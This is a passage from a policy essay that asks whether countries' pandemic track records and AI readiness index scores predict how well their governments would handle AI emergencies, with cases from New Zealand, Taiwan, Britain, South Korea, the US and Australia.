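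New Zealand had the best pandemic results on some measures. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* reports that it had 35 fewer deaths per 100,000 people over five years than its earlier trend predicted. Being surrounded by ocean helped it in 2020 but does not protect it from software, and it ranks only 37th on the Oxford index, the lowest of the twelve. In July 2025 it became the last OECD country to publish a national AI strategy, and it chose to rely mainly on existing laws. Iida and colleagues do name it among the countries setting up AI safety institutes.

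Taiwan would be an even better test, but the indices measure it poorly. The IMF gives it no overall score because too much data on its digital infrastructure is missing. It ranks 31st in the Oxford index, with a score of 57 out of 100 for AI infrastructure, slightly below New Zealand's. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that frontier AI runs on. This gives its government a kind of influence over AI developers that almost no other small government has, and a ranking based on domestic data centres and networks can miss it.

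In all four of the other countries, specific strengths and weaknesses seem to last longer than overall rankings. This pattern deserves caution because it was picked out after the fact from four well-known cases, and choosing other episodes could easily support a different account of each country.

### Is it still the same government?

Many of the officials and ministers whose work determined a country's 2020 ranking have since left. If 15% of an agency's staff leave each year, 38% of those who worked there in 2020 will still be there in 2026. The share is probably lower in temporary units that governments set up for the pandemic.

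Ministers change faster. Andy Burnham is Britain's fifth prime minister since the first lockdown. New Zealand replaced its Labour government in late 2023, South Korea has had three elected presidents since 2020, and the United States has changed presidents twice.

Institutions can survive a change of government. AISI was founded under a Conservative prime minister and has grown under two Labour ones. South Korea's current president made Jeong Eun-kyeong, who led the country's disease agency in 2020, his health minister in 2025. But an institution lasts only if each new government wants to fund it, and the spending becomes harder to justify as the emergency recedes.

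Britain stopped its COVID-19 infection survey in March 2023. The decision was defensible, since the survey was expensive and few people were dying of the virus by then. But it meant losing the interviewers, couriers and laboratory contracts behind the survey, and a new one would need months to reach the same size. In August 2025, the US health department said it was winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The first two vaccines that Operation Warp Speed delivered used this technology. Companies and universities still have the knowledge, but the government has become a less dependable customer for it.

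Capacity can also grow after a failure, as it did in South Korea between 2015 and 2020. What a government did with its pandemic experience therefore matters for predictions about AI, but none of the rankings covers it. Two countries with equal death rates in 2020 could be in very different positions now if one kept its specialists and the other let them go.

### Scoring plans before the test

AI readiness indices may be repeating a mistake made in measuring pandemic preparedness. The GHS Index gave countries credit for emergency plans that had almost no relation to deaths. The policy capacity pillar of the Oxford index has a similar weakness. The four countries with a perfect 100 are Australia, Britain, Egypt and Serbia. Switzerland has 39, less than half of Nigeria's score.

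Egypt scores two and a half times as high as Switzerland on this pillar, but the gap doesn't reflect how capable their governments are. Countries do well on the pillar if they have an up-to-date national AI strategy, a budget for it and international commitments. Those are worth having, but publishing a strategy is much easier than carrying it out. Iida and colleagues report that 13 countries in sub-Saharan Africa have strategies that promise to monitor the risks of AI, but only four of those strategies set out in detail how to assess those risks.

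There are few alternatives to counting strategies across 195 countries, because nobody can watch all those governments deal with an AI emergency. The GHS Index had the same problem in October 2019. Within three years, researchers could compare its scores with millions of deaths and keep only the indicators that had been useful. AI indices have not yet had a test on that scale.

The corrected Oxford index, published in January 2026, ranked Australia joint first in the world for policy capacity and fourth for resilience, the pillar that includes preparing for new risks to national security. The Medicare breach came five months later, and the government learned of it only from an email that it was slow to read.

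One incident is weak evidence against an index, and officials elsewhere might have done no better. But it suggests some indicators that would be easy to collect and harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. A researcher could send a test warning to each government's published contact for AI incidents and time the reply, or ask an agency how many days it took to begin testing the last major model. The results would cover fewer countries than the current indices but would measure how governments respond in practice.
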